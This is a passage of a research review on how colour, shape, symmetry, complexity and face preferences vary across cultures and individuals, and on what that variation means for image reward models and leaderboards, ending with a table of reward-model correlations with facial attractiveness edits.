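In 2010, the psychologists Stephen Palmer and Karen Schloss proposed an explanation that could cover both the agreement and the exceptions. Their ecological valence theory holds that people like a colour to the extent that they like the things they associate with it. On this theory, people like blue because they associate it with clear sky and clean water, and dislike brownish yellow because they associate it with rotten food and faeces. Colour preferences would then be useful, because they would draw people towards things that are good for them.

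Testing the theory takes several groups of people. One group rates the colours, another lists objects that have each colour, and others rate how much they like the objects and how well each object matches the colour. The prediction for colour $c$ is a weighted average:

$$W_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{o=1}^{n_c} w_{co}\,v_o$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of objects listed for the colour, $w_{co}$ is how well object $o$ matches it, and $v_o$ is how much people like the object. If people list only sky (match 0.9, liking 80) and bruises (match 0.5, liking −60) for a certain blue, the prediction is $(72-30)/2 = 21$.

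Because people in different places know and like different things, the theory predicts that a culture's own associations should explain its colour preferences better than another culture's do. It also predicts some worldwide agreement, because nearly everyone likes clear sky. Al-Rasheed, Franklin and Maule (2022), in *A test of the ecological valence theory of color preference*, tested the theory with 409 students in Saudi Arabia and compared the result with earlier ones:

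| Participants | Variation in colour preference explained by associated objects |
|---|---|
| United States | 80% |
| United Kingdom | 66% |
| Saudi Arabia | 50% |
| Japan | 37% |
| Himba | 23%, in the opposite direction |

The theory works best in the country where its creators developed it. Even there, the 80% applies to a group's average preferences, and Al-Rasheed and colleagues note that the theory is much worse at predicting individual preferences. It would therefore be a poor way to estimate a personal score.

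The percentages are squared correlations, so they don't show that the Himba correlation was negative (−0.48). On average, the Himba preferred colours that they associated with things they disliked. The theory predicts a positive correlation, so it is hard to accept Al-Rasheed and colleagues' interpretation of the 23% as a sign that associations with objects contribute to colour preference in every culture.

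Taylor and colleagues argue more convincingly that the Himba liked vivid colours, and that many of the vivid things around them were unpleasant, such as blood, bad water and the autumn leaves that come before a barren winter. Among the men, the summed ratings of the objects linked to each colour explained 49% of the variation in colour preference, but only 11% after the researchers accounted for chroma. Among the women, the correlation with associated objects was not significant even before this adjustment.

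The prediction about blue also failed, although its premise was correct. The Himba rated sky, clouds and fresh water positively and associated all three with light blue or light cyan, but they gave both colours low ratings. The prediction that a culture's own associations best explain its colour preferences partly succeeded. British associations explained British preferences well and Himba preferences hardly at all, but Himba associations predicted Himba preferences in the wrong direction.

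Symbolic associations might explain some colour preferences that objects don't. Al-Rasheed and colleagues describe unpublished data in which symbolic associations, such as white with peace, explained 54% of the variation in Chinese colour preferences, compared with 25% for objects. In the United States, objects explained more than symbols did. The Saudi students listed more abstract concepts than objects, but the concepts explained only 29% of the variation in their preferences. Using objects and concepts as separate predictors raised the variation explained from 50% to 59%.

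A competing theory derives colour preferences from how colours stimulate the eye's cone cells. It explained 70% of the variation in preferences in a 2007 study of British and Chinese adults, in which the colours varied only in hue. Taylor and colleagues used 24 colours that also varied in lightness and chroma, and the theory then explained less than a quarter of the variation for either sex in either culture. No current theory would let a developer calculate a population's colour preferences without asking people from that population.

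### Colour in pictures

Even a reliable preference for a patch of colour may not apply to an object of that colour. *Most and Least Preferred Colours Differ According to Object Context* reports that people named blue as their favourite colour overall but preferred white for rooms and black for clothing. The participants only imagined the colours, so the study can't separate hue from lightness. Still, a reward model that gave extra points for blue would probably misjudge many pictures of living rooms.

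Preferences for saturation also depend on context. *Swipes and Saves* (Leder, Hakala and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on phone photographs, suggests that people often prefer the more saturated of two versions of an image, but probably only while it still looks natural.

The best cross-cultural evidence on whole colour schemes comes from Nakauchi, Kondo and colleagues (2022), in *Universality and superiority in preference for chromatic composition of art paintings*. They showed Japanese and Portuguese participants four versions of each painting, one with its original colours and three with every hue shifted by 90°, 180° or 270° around the colour circle. The shifts preserved the lightness of each point and the painting's average colour. None of the participants knew the paintings, and they had to pick their favourite version of each.

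People chose the original colours roughly 70% of the time with one set of ten paintings and 63% with another, as inferred from the differences between conditions that Nakauchi and colleagues report. Random choice would give 25%. Nationality had a small effect with the first set and none with the second. The preference also didn't depend much on recognising objects. It persisted when the researchers cut the paintings into squares and shuffled them, and even when they mixed squares from different paintings. It disappeared only when each square had its own random hue shift.

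This looks like much stronger agreement than the 0.46 for hue differences, but the two experiments measured different things. A shift of 90° or more disturbs the usual links between hue and lightness, and may produce combinations that no painter would choose. Japanese and Portuguese viewers could agree in rejecting those and still disagree about which of two good palettes is better. Two images generated from the same prompt will often differ more as two good palettes do than as a painting and its shifted copy do. The experiment also compared only two countries, and mostly young people. It does show that colour preferences in a picture can be strong and shared even if preferences for bare pairs of colours are not. A general liking for blue doesn't explain these preferences, since a painting's average hue had no detectable effect on how often people chose the original.

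### Curved and angular objects

Many more studies have examined the preference for curves. *How universal is preference for visual curvature?* (Chuquichambi, Vartanian and colleagues, 2022) combined 309 results from 61 studies of adults. On average, people rated curved stimuli 0.39 standard deviations higher than angular ones. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a random rating of a curved stimulus will be higher than a random rating of an angular one about 61% of the time.

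The analysis left out experiments in which people chose between two images shown together, so it doesn't include the comparison of Spain, Mexico and Ghana. In that study, people chose the curved object 55% to 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.20 to 0.36 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The choices between paintings imply a gap of 1.6 to 2.0 in favour of the original colours, if we extend the formula to four options and assume that people liked the three altered versions equally. Curvature could tip a close decision between two images, but other differences would easily outweigh it.

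Even this small effect may shrink under ordinary rating conditions. The participants in Spain, Mexico and Ghana saw the photographs only briefly, whereas people who rate images for a reward model can usually look as long as they like. *Shape familiarity modulates preference for curvature in drawings of common-use objects* found a preference for curved drawings, but it also cites two studies in which the preference for photographs of real curved objects weakened or vanished when people had more time. One explanation is that people mainly see the outline in a quick look, and with more time they can think about what the object is and what it's for.

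Chuquichambi and colleagues found that viewing time, the kind of stimulus, the viewer's expertise and the exact question all changed how strongly people preferred curves. They conclude that the preference is reliable but not universal. Some people in nearly every sample prefer angular shapes. Training in architecture can reduce the liking for curves, but expertise doesn't always have this effect. *Do observers like curvature or do they dislike angularity?* describes a study in which non-experts preferred circles to hexagons, but only experts preferred the curved versions of irregular polygons.

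Why people prefer curves is also unsettled. One proposal is that sharp edges signal danger. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans also preferred curved objects in experiments, which is consistent with an inherited response. *Reassessing the curvature effect in tables and chairs* (Chuquichambi, Trawinski and colleagues, 2025) describes another explanation, that curves are easier for the visual system to process. Neither explains why Japanese participants in the ten-country study preferred straight lines. The wider literature doesn't show how common such exceptions are, because most studies have used psychology students, who are often predominantly women (*The role of gender and academic degree on preference for smooth curvature*).

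### Symmetry depends on the object

People in several cultures like symmetrical patterns. *Symmetry preference in shapes, faces, flowers and landscapes* (Bertamini et al., 2019) cites similar results from Britain and Egypt for abstract patterns. However, Americans and Nigerians had opposite preferences for regularity in the 1995 comparison, so the preference for symmetry may not be universal.

Bertamini et al. asked whether the preference also holds for pictures of real things. They took greyscale images of faces, flowers and landscapes, along with abstract shapes, and made a perfectly symmetrical version of each. Forty-two students in Liverpool rated the images for beauty, and each student saw only one version of any image. The average differences between the symmetrical and the original images, in standard deviations of each student's own ratings, were:

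| Kind of image | Effect of perfect symmetry on beauty |
|---|---|
| Abstract shapes | +0.28 |
| Faces | +0.09 |
| Flowers | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Landscapes | −0.17 |

The preference for symmetry was about three times as strong for abstract shapes as for faces, and for landscapes people preferred asymmetry. Bertamini et al. suggest that people associate symmetry with single objects. A mountain valley whose left half mirrors its right looks artificial. A reward model that learned to favour symmetry from logos and patterns could therefore score landscapes less accurately.

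All these effects are much smaller than the differences between kinds of images. On the same scale, the average landscape scored 1.34 and the average angular shape −0.62, a gap of nearly two standard deviations. Symmetry explained only about 1% of the variation in landscape ratings.

Students who preferred symmetrical faces were no more likely than the others to prefer symmetrical flowers. A personal score with a single setting for symmetry would therefore often be wrong, because the same person may want symmetry in a face but not in a flower. The experiment tested 42 students from one British university, so it can't show whether people elsewhere distinguish between objects and scenes in the same way.

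## Visual complexity

Visual complexity is roughly how much there is to see in a picture. It depends on the number and variety of elements and how irregularly they are arranged. A crowded market scene, for example, is more complex than a plain studio portrait. If a reward model gives higher scores to detailed pictures, tuning will push a generator towards detail in almost everything it makes, so it matters whether people agree on how much detail they like.

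### Measuring complexity

The most direct method is to ask people how complex a picture looks. Researchers also use two measures that a computer can calculate.

One measure of visual complexity is compressed file size. Compression programs store repeated content in less space, so a picture of a blank wall shrinks much more than a picture of a crowd. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) found a correlation of 0.95 between file size and average ratings of complexity for a set of grey patterns. The correlation is probably weaker for photographs, because camera noise makes a file larger without making the scene look busier. Even for simple drawings, file size and perceived complexity can differ. *Aesthetic Perception of Line Patterns* notes that curved lines contain more orientations than straight ones but can look less complex.

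The other measure is fractal dimension, which suits patterns that have similar structure at different scales, such as coastlines. To estimate it, researchers lay a grid of square boxes over the pattern, count the boxes that contain part of it, and repeat the count with smaller boxes. If $L$ is the side of a box and $N$ is the count, then

$$N \propto \left(\frac{1}{L}\right)^{D}$$

and $D$ is the fractal dimension. Halving the side of the boxes doubles the count for a straight line ($D=1$) and quadruples it for a solid area ($D=2$). For a jagged coastline with a dimension of 1.5, the count rises by a factor of 2.8, because smaller boxes pick up more of the detail.

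### Berlyne's inverted U

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that people like moderately complex pictures best, so a graph of liking against complexity is shaped like an upside-down U. He proposed that complexity raises arousal (roughly, how stimulated the viewer is) and that arousal is most pleasant at a moderate level.

Researchers have found the inverted U with many kinds of images, but not consistently. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* cites studies in which liking fell as complexity increased, others in which liking rose, and others in which it peaked at intermediate complexity. Chamberlain describes overall support for Berlyne's idea as limited, partly because researchers define and vary complexity in different ways. The theory also doesn't predict where the peak should be. If liking rises steadily in an experiment, a defender can say that all the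 images were simpler than the optimum, which makes the theory hard to refute.

According to fluency theory, a competing account, people enjoy what their visual system can process easily, so liking should fall as complexity rises. The pleasure-interest model adds a second stage, in which motivated viewers process a picture more deliberately and can come to enjoy it even if it is challenging.

### An average that suits few

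Güçlütürk and colleagues suspected that the inverted U might come from averaging people with different tastes. They showed 30 people 144 patterns, each a square filled with circles, hexagons, squares or triangles of decreasing size. Participants saw each pattern for one second and rated from 1 to 9 how much they liked it. In a second round, they rated how complex each pattern was.

The average liking ratings formed an inverted U as complexity rose. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group participants with similar ratings. They tried between two and eight groups, and two fitted best. As complexity rose, liking fell among 20 of the participants (a correlation of −0.79) and rose among the other 10 (0.87). Both groups rated the patterns' complexity similarly, so they seem to have perceived it in the same way but differed in how much they liked it.

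An invented example shows what this could mean for a reward model. Two groups of equal size rate simple, medium and complex images:

| | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

Medium-complexity images have the highest average, but nobody likes them best. A single score fitted to these averages would steer a generator towards medium complexity for everyone. That is a decent compromise if everyone has to get the same image, since each person rates it only one point below their favourite, but a poor result if the generator could have given each user their favourite. The problem isn't visible in the averages alone, because they would be the same if every rater had given 4.5, 6 and 4.5.

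The average in the example peaks only because the groups' curves bend. If group 1 had given 7, 4.5 and 2, and group 2 the reverse, all three averages would be 4.5. Two straight lines average to a straight line, so the inverted U that Güçlütürk and colleagues found can't come from one group whose liking falls at a constant rate and another whose liking rises at a constant rate. In at least one group, liking must have levelled off or turned. Their statistical comparison favoured two straight lines over a single inverted U, but they had formed the groups from the same liking ratings, which gave the two-group model an advantage.

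Larger studies suggest that many people do prefer intermediate complexity. Spehar, Walker and Taylor (2016), in *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, had 278 students in Sydney choose between pairs of computer-generated patterns. About half preferred patterns of intermediate complexity, a fifth preferred the simplest, a fifth preferred the most complex, and the rest had no clear preference. In a second experiment, 50 students judged five different kinds of image, and the three preferences were more evenly split (32%, 31% and 27%).

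In the second experiment, each student tended to prefer a similar level of complexity across the five kinds of image, but liking symmetry in faces did not predict liking it in flowers. A setting for complexity might therefore be useful in a personal score. However, all the images came from the same random patterns, so the result may not extend to portraits and landscapes.

Medium complexity was also the most common preference in a study of websites. *Keep it Simple* (Baughan, August and colleagues, 2020) analysed ratings from 165 volunteers from 40 countries, after excluding 25 people without a clear preference. Of the 165, 93 gave their highest ratings to medium-complexity pages, 39 to simple ones and 33 to complex ones. A score that favoured medium complexity would suit just over half of them.

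*Individual Differences in Perceived Complexity, Visual Discomfort, and Preference* (Spehar and Wilde, 2026), the newest study, shows that people agree more about how complex images are than about how much they like them. In the study, 89 students in Sydney rated abstract images that varied in type and in their balance of coarse and fine detail. These two properties explained 54.5% of the variation in complexity ratings, but only 4.6% of the variation in liking. When the researchers fitted a straight line to each student's liking ratings, 53 students leaned towards simpler images and 36 towards more complex ones. These counts don't show how many students preferred medium complexity, because a straight line can't detect that preference.

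The students also rated how uncomfortable the images were to look at. All but three found the more complex images more uncomfortable, so at least 33 of the 36 who leaned towards complex images also found them more uncomfortable. Asking raters which image is more pleasant to look at could give different training data from asking which one they like.

A person's preference is hard to guess from their other characteristics. Spehar and Wilde gave the students four questionnaires on autistic traits, ADHD traits and sensory sensitivity, but adding the scores to their model raised the explained variation in liking only from 4.6% to 6.1%. Güçlütürk and colleagues cite studies linking a taste for complex art to openness to experience and to visiting museums, but these links also explain little of the variation.

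### Fractal patterns on four continents

Street, Forsythe and colleagues (2016), in *A Complex Story*, tested whether preferences for complexity depend on where people live. They recruited 443 people aged 17 to 88 in Europe, Central Asia, Africa and North America. Each participant chose one pattern from each of 57 pairs of black-and-white patterns with fractal dimensions from 1.1 to 1.9. Earlier research had suggested that people everywhere prefer dimensions between 1.3 and 1.5.

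The researchers fitted one statistical model to choices of the more complex pattern in a pair and another to choices of a pattern in the middle range:

| Group | Chose the more complex pattern | Chose the mid-range pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 22% | 85% |
| North America | 8% | 89% |
| Central Asia | 3% | 83% |
| Women | 20% | 88% |
| Men | 5% | 86% |

The estimate for African participants choosing the more complex pattern was about 17%, which did not differ significantly from the estimate for Europeans. Street and colleagues conclude that the liking for mid-range patterns appears to be universal, while the liking for complexity varies with continent, gender and age.

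The numbers are too doubtful to support such a neat contrast. The most popular dimension was 1.2, which is outside the supposedly universal range. Participants chose patterns with that dimension an average of 6.9 times and those with the least popular dimension 4.7 times. We would expect a much larger difference if people almost always rejected the more complex pattern. The paper also reports identical fit statistics for the two models, and its participant counts by continent add up to 493, with only 24 from North America.

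The gender difference is easier to see in the raw choices. Men most often chose patterns with a dimension of 1.2 and women most often chose 1.6, although women's choices were more evenly spread. Averaging the two groups would again hide their different peaks.

### First impressions of websites

The largest cross-cultural study of complexity used websites. For *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World*, Reinecke and Gajos (2014) collected about 2.4 million ratings from nearly 40,000 online volunteers. Each volunteer saw 30 screenshots from a set of 430, for half a second each, and rated their visual appeal from 1 to 9. They then rated the same 30 again.

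To score the pages for complexity and colourfulness, the researchers used formulas from an earlier study, Reinecke, Yeh and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting users' first impressions of website aesthetics*. The complexity score rests on features such as the number of text areas and images. For each group of participants, Reinecke and Gajos then estimated the score at which average appeal was highest:

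| Participants | Best-liked complexity (1–10) | Best-liked colourfulness (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Countries, lowest to highest | 2.5 to 4.8 | 3.6 to 7.6 |
| Age groups, lowest to highest | 4.1 to 4.7 | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| Men | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Women | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Education below high school | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| PhD | 4.0 | 5.0 |

On average, moderately complex pages appealed most, and appeal fell much more for very complex pages than for very simple ones. Two earlier studies had found only a steady decline in appeal as complexity increased. Reinecke and Gajos attribute the difference to their set of pages, which included simpler ones than the earlier studies used.

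The country comparison covers 43 countries and excludes people who had lived abroad for six months or more or had a parent of another nationality. Russians preferred the simplest pages, with their preference peaking at a complexity of 2.5. The peaks for Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mexico and Chile were between 4.6 and 4.8. Preferred colourfulness varied more, with peaks between 3.6 and 4.4 for Finland, Russia, France and Germany, 6.1 for the United States, 6.9 for Chile and Malaysia, and 7.6 for Macedonia. Western countries did not share one taste, as was also true of shapes and colours in the ten-country study.

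Of all age groups, people over 50 preferred the most complex pages, with a peak of 4.7, compared with 4.1 to 4.2 for those aged 40 or younger. Several laboratory studies cited by Güçlütürk and colleagues found instead that older people preferred simpler images. Reinecke and Gajos suggest that older users may have been used to the text-heavy pages of the early web. If so, the preference comes from their generation's experience, and people who reach 50 today may not share it.

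Familiarity could also explain some of the differences between countries. *A Case for Design Localization* (Nordhoff, August and colleagues, 2018) compared 80,901 popular websites from 44 countries and found that typical complexity and colourfulness varied by country. People may come to like the designs they see every day, but designers may also be following local taste, and a comparison of existing pages can't separate these two explanations.

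These peaks may not transfer directly to generated images. A web page is complex largely because of its text, most of the pages were in English, and half a second is much less time than a rater usually spends on an image. The volunteers were also internet users who could follow instructions in English.

Whether people in a country prefer simple or complex pictures may also depend on the kind of picture. *Cross-cultural comparison of beauty judgments in visual art* reports that Japanese speakers found simpler paintings more beautiful, while German speakers favoured more complex ones. However, Baughan and colleagues cite evidence that people from East Asia may prefer highly complex websites.

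### Between countries and between people

A country's peak is also an average, so it can hide a split like the one in the invented example. If the two groups in that example made up different shares of each country, medium images would have the highest average wherever group 1 was between 20% and 80% of the population. A country where a quarter of people like simple images best would then have the same peak as one where three quarters do. Equal peaks therefore don't show that two countries have the same tastes, and a low peak like Russia's doesn't show that nearly all Russians like simple pages.

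In the website study, complexity and colourfulness, together with differences in their effects by country, age, gender and education, explained 7% of the variation in ratings. The part due to country must be smaller, although Reinecke and Gajos don't report it separately. Their model also doesn't capture any cultural differences over other features of a page, such as layout or subject.

Adding terms for the individual page and the individual rater raised the explained variation to 47%. These terms account for each page's general popularity and each rater's generosity, so the remaining 53% combines private taste and noise. The noise was probably modest, because the difference between a person's two ratings of a page had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. This figure somewhat understates the noise, since the researchers had dropped the 4.9% of rating pairs that differed by more than two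 points. Even so, much of the 53% is probably stable disagreement between individuals. A user's earlier choices would therefore probably give a developer a better estimate of how much detail that user wants in a picture than the user's country would.

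## Faces

People agree more about faces than about many other kinds of picture. In Vienna, private taste made up about a third of stable taste for faces (a beholder index of 0.36), compared with three quarters for abstract paintings. That agreement helps a developer who wants one score for everyone, but it can also distort the score, because raters tend to rank a picture of an attractive person higher even when asked about image quality.

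### Agreement across cultures

Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000), in *Maxims or Myths of Beauty*, combined earlier studies in which people judged the attractiveness of faces. For each group of studies they calculated how reliable the raters' average was and how well two individual raters agreed:

| Adult raters and faces | Samples | Reliability of the average | Agreement between two raters |
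|---|---|---|---|
| Same culture and ethnic group | 88 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Same culture, different ethnic groups | 9 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Different countries and ethnic groups | 17 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Langlois and colleagues base their conclusions on the reliability of the average rating, and take the value of 0.94 as a sign of a possibly universal standard. But this statistic, like Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of raters, and ten raters whose ratings correlate pairwise at 0.47 give a reliability of 0.90. The agreement between two raters is more useful for predicting what one person will like, and 0.47 is close to the 0.50 implied by the Vienna variances.

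Raters from different countries agreed more than raters from the same country. A universal standard can't explain this, because people from the same country would share it too. The rows are not a controlled comparison, because the three groups of studies used different faces and different numbers of raters. The cross-cultural row also includes only nine studies. It is good evidence that people in different countries agree substantially, but not that they agree as much as people in the same country do.

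Agreement also depends on whose faces people are judging. In *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences*, White Scottish and Black South African students agreed more about Scottish faces than about African ones. The researchers suggest this is because both groups were familiar with European features, while the Scots had seen fewer African faces. A test using only European faces would have made the two groups' tastes look more alike.

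### Averageness, symmetry and sex differences

To explain the agreement, psychologists have looked for features that make a face attractive everywhere. *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty* (Rhodes, 2006) reviews the three main candidates: averageness, symmetry and sexual dimorphism. Averageness is closeness to the mathematically average face of a population. Researchers can create an average face by marking the same points on many photographs, averaging their positions and blending the images. Sexual dimorphism refers to the traits that distinguish men's faces from women's, such as a heavier jaw and brow in men and a smaller chin and fuller lips in women.

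Rhodes combined the studies of each feature and reported its average correlation with attractiveness:

| Feature | All studies | Unaltered faces only |
|---|---|---|
| Averageness | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Symmetry | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Femininity in women's faces | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Masculinity in men's faces | −0.12 | 0.35 |

In studies of unaltered faces, femininity accounts for about 41% of the variation in the attractiveness of women's faces, averageness for 16% and symmetry for 5%. These percentages are squared correlations.

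Some results depend heavily on how researchers edited the photographs. Early studies made symmetrical faces by joining one half of a face to its own mirror image. If the person's nose bent to one side, the new nose came out too wide or too narrow, and people disliked the result (a correlation of −0.62). When researchers blended the whole face with its mirror image instead, people liked the symmetrical version (0.43). Rhodes attributes the apparent preference for feminised men to poor test images, because blending many men's faces removes coarse skin and square jaws.

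The correlation between averageness and attractiveness was 0.47 when people rated how average a face looked, but only 0.09 when researchers measured the face. Rhodes trusts the ratings more because the measurements captured only part of a face's structure and nothing about its skin. Averageness had the same effect in Western and non-Western faces (0.59), but there were only nine non-Western samples. For symmetry, the correlation was 0.32 in Western faces and 0.11 in non-Western ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

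In *Preferences for Symmetry in Human Faces in Two Cultures* (2007), Little, Apicella and Marlowe tested preferences for facial symmetry in the UK and among the Hadza, the hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who also took part in the colour research. They showed 42 Hadza and 78 people from the UK pairs of opposite-sex faces, each pair an original and a version with symmetrical features. The Hadza chose the symmetrical face 61.9% of the time and the British participants 56.5%, both reliably above the 50% expected by chance.

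The preference for symmetry is modest in both groups. The percentages correspond to Bradley–Terry score gaps of 0.49 and 0.26, similar to the gaps for curved objects. The paper reports standardised effects of 1.54 and 1.03, but dividing each group's distance from 50% by its standard deviation gives 0.76 and 0.51. Little and colleagues suggest that the Hadza may prefer symmetry more strongly because disease is a greater threat to them and symmetry may signal health. However, the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.046), and an interviewer showed the Hadza printed cards in person, while the British participants took the test online.

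### Which cues survive in natural photographs

When an edited pair of faces differs only in symmetry, even a weak preference can decide the choice. Ordinary faces differ in many ways at once, so Kleisner, Tureček and colleagues (2024), in *Distinctiveness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity, affect facial attractiveness*, measured 1,550 unedited photographs from Brazil, Cameroon, Czechia, Colombia, India, Namibia, Romania, Turkey, the UK and Vietnam. The people photographed had neutral expressions and wore no make-up where possible. Opposite-sex raters from each person's own culture rated their attractiveness.

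The researchers marked 72 points on every face and calculated three numbers. Distinctiveness, the opposite of averageness, was the distance from the average face of the same sex and country. Asymmetry was the distance between a face and its mirror image. They measured how feminine or masculine a face was by its position on a line between the average man's face and the average woman's. They then estimated the effects of all three on attractiveness together.

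Distinctive faces were less attractive in both sexes and in all ten countries. Women's faces were more attractive everywhere when they were more feminine, with a standardised effect of 0.24. Masculinity made almost no difference to ratings of men's faces (−0.03), and symmetry had no clear benefit for either sex. Kleisner and colleagues point out that an asymmetrical face is nearly always distinctive, so in a study that measures only symmetry, an effect of averageness can look like an effect of symmetry.

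Kočnar, Saribay and Kleisner (2019), in *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures*, showed the same 120 Czech faces to raters in six European countries and in Brazil, India, Cameroon and Namibia. Raters generally preferred faces that were closer to the average and more feminine, for men's faces as well as women's. *Further evidence that averageness and femininity rather than symmetry and masculinity* (Lee, 2025) notes that several effects found with edited photographs shrink or disappear when people rate unedited ones. Studies that use edited photographs may therefore show which features people can use to judge attractiveness, rather than which ones they normally use.

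Averageness and femininity in women's faces have the strongest evidence as cues to attractiveness shared across cultures. Symmetry has at most a small effect of its own, and masculinity has no consistent effect.

Two countries that both prefer average faces could still rank the same two faces in opposite orders, because a face close to the Vietnamese average could be distinctive in the UK. Kleisner and colleagues didn't test this, since they compared each face with the average for its own country and nobody rated faces from another culture. *Facial averageness and attractiveness in an isolated population* (2007) suggests that people learn the average from the faces around them. Participants generally preferred more average faces, but Hadza judges, who had seen few Europeans, showed no significant preference for averageness in European faces.

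A reward model that learned to favour average faces would probably use the average of its training images. If most of those images showed Europeans, the model could penalise faces that are ordinary elsewhere.

### Different standards in different places

The evidence about preferences for sexual dimorphism is less consistent once researchers include small-scale societies. *Human preferences for sexually dimorphic faces may be evolutionarily novel* (Scott, Clark and colleagues, 2014) tested 12 populations with very different levels of economic development and found preferences for exaggerated masculine or feminine traits only in highly developed environments. If these preferences were an ancient adaptation for choosing a mate, we would expect to find them in small-scale societies too. Scott and colleagues propose that people in cities see so many unfamiliar faces that they can notice links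 between facial traits and behaviour that would be too subtle to detect in a village.

*Women's preferences for men's facial masculinity are strongest under favorable ecological conditions* reports that women in more developed and more urban countries had stronger preferences for masculine faces. The paper also cites a study from El Salvador in which women with internet access had a stronger preference for masculine faces than women without it, so exposure to media might contribute to this preference.

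However, measurements of natural photographs don't show the same divide. *How and why patterns of sexual dimorphism in human faces vary* reports that people did not prefer measured masculinity in any population, including the mostly rural African samples and the urban European and South American ones. City life may therefore affect how people respond to exaggerated masculine features but have little effect on how they judge ordinary men. The later finding that femininity raised women's ratings in Cameroon and Namibia is also hard to reconcile with a purely urban preference, although neither sample came from hunter-gatherers.

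In *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) object to searching for universal features at all. They used people's responses to faces of young women to model which features each person and each group found attractive, rather than testing averageness or femininity. Western Europeans and East Asians relied on different features, which Zhan and colleagues take as evidence against universal beauty. Both groups may prefer faces near their local average, which could explain part of the difference if those averages differ. The practical result for a developer is the same, since the two groups would still want different faces.

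Culture is only one source of disagreement. In 2015, Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer published a study of why individuals differ, which began with an online test of more than 35,000 volunteers' face preferences (Wellesley College, *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences*, 2015). Medical News Today reports that two people chosen at random agreed only 48% on average, even after the researchers allowed for inconsistency in each person's own preferences. This is close to the even split between shared and private taste that Hönekopp found.

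The researchers then compared identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with non-identical twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes determined taste in faces, identical twins would agree much more than non-identical ones. The New Statesman (2015) reports that 78% of the differences between people were due to individual environment, which means experiences that siblings don't share, such as having different friends. In twin studies, this category usually also includes measurement error, so experience may explain somewhat less than 78%.

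*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* reports similar results for faces, scenes and abstract images. Genes had little effect on which images people preferred but a substantial effect on how typical their taste was.

The twin comparison shows that a developer could infer little about a user's private taste in faces, even from knowing the user's family. It can't measure differences between cultures, because twins normally grow up in the same one.

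### When raters confuse attractiveness with quality

People tend to judge attractive adults more favorably on qualities other than looks, a tendency psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. Langlois and colleagues also combined studies in which people judged adults they had met or knew. The results correspond to 62% of attractive adults receiving an above-average judgment on qualities such as social skill and competence, compared with 38% of unattractive adults.

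Mannering and colleagues tested whether the halo also extends to image quality. They recruited 51 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and kept 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. Participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" under one version of the instructions and by "aesthetic preference" under the other. They then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was, from 0 to 100.

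The instructions described all the images as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity faces. This deception let the researchers look only at the two real photographs in each set. If participants had judged fidelity alone, the attractiveness of the people pictured should have made no difference.

Participants tended to give the higher rank to the real face they found more attractive, whether they were asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006) or fidelity (p = 0.0018), though the effect was weaker for fidelity (p = 0.028 for the difference). More trustworthy faces also tended to rank higher, but the evidence was weaker. Familiarity had no significant effect. Participants who took longer appeared to be less influenced by attractiveness, but this could have been chance.

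The p-values show that the effect is unlikely to be an accident, but they don't measure its size. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking could have influenced the ratings. Differences in lighting and focus between celebrity photographs may also have affected the results. None of the real photographs in the experiment carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but a skilled photographer can make both the picture better and the person in it more attractive. A larger experiment using photographs of ordinary people taken under identical conditions would give a better estimate.

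Mannering and colleagues then asked whether the effect could change a leaderboard. LMArena ranks generators by Elo ratings, a system originally made for chess that is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The researchers treated real photographs and AI-generated faces as two competitors, both starting at 1,500 points, and replayed participants' choices in random order 10,000 times. In one comparison they selected attractive AI faces and less attractive real ones, and in the other they did the reverse:

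| Instruction | AI lead when AI faces were more attractive (67.9 against 34.1) | Real lead when real faces were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 117 | −3 |
| Aesthetic preference | 131 | 24 |
| Both together | 124 | 12 |

With a lead of 124 points, the AI face would win about 67% of the time, and with a lead of 12, the real face would win about 52%. The first lead is larger partly because the faces differed in attractiveness by 34 points in that comparison and by only 10 in the second. Mannering and colleagues chose the pairs to show that a leaderboard could be vulnerable, so the 124-point lead isn't an estimate of how distorted LMArena's ranking is now.

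### Attractiveness in reward models

Raters' habits matter more if reward models learn them. To test whether they do, Mannering and colleagues used an editing program to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes in 100 CelebA-HQ photographs, including "young", "chubby", "pale skin" and "attractive". They made four random edits of each photograph per attribute, for a total of 16,000 images, and scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face".

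| Scoring model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Not in the top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Not in the top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

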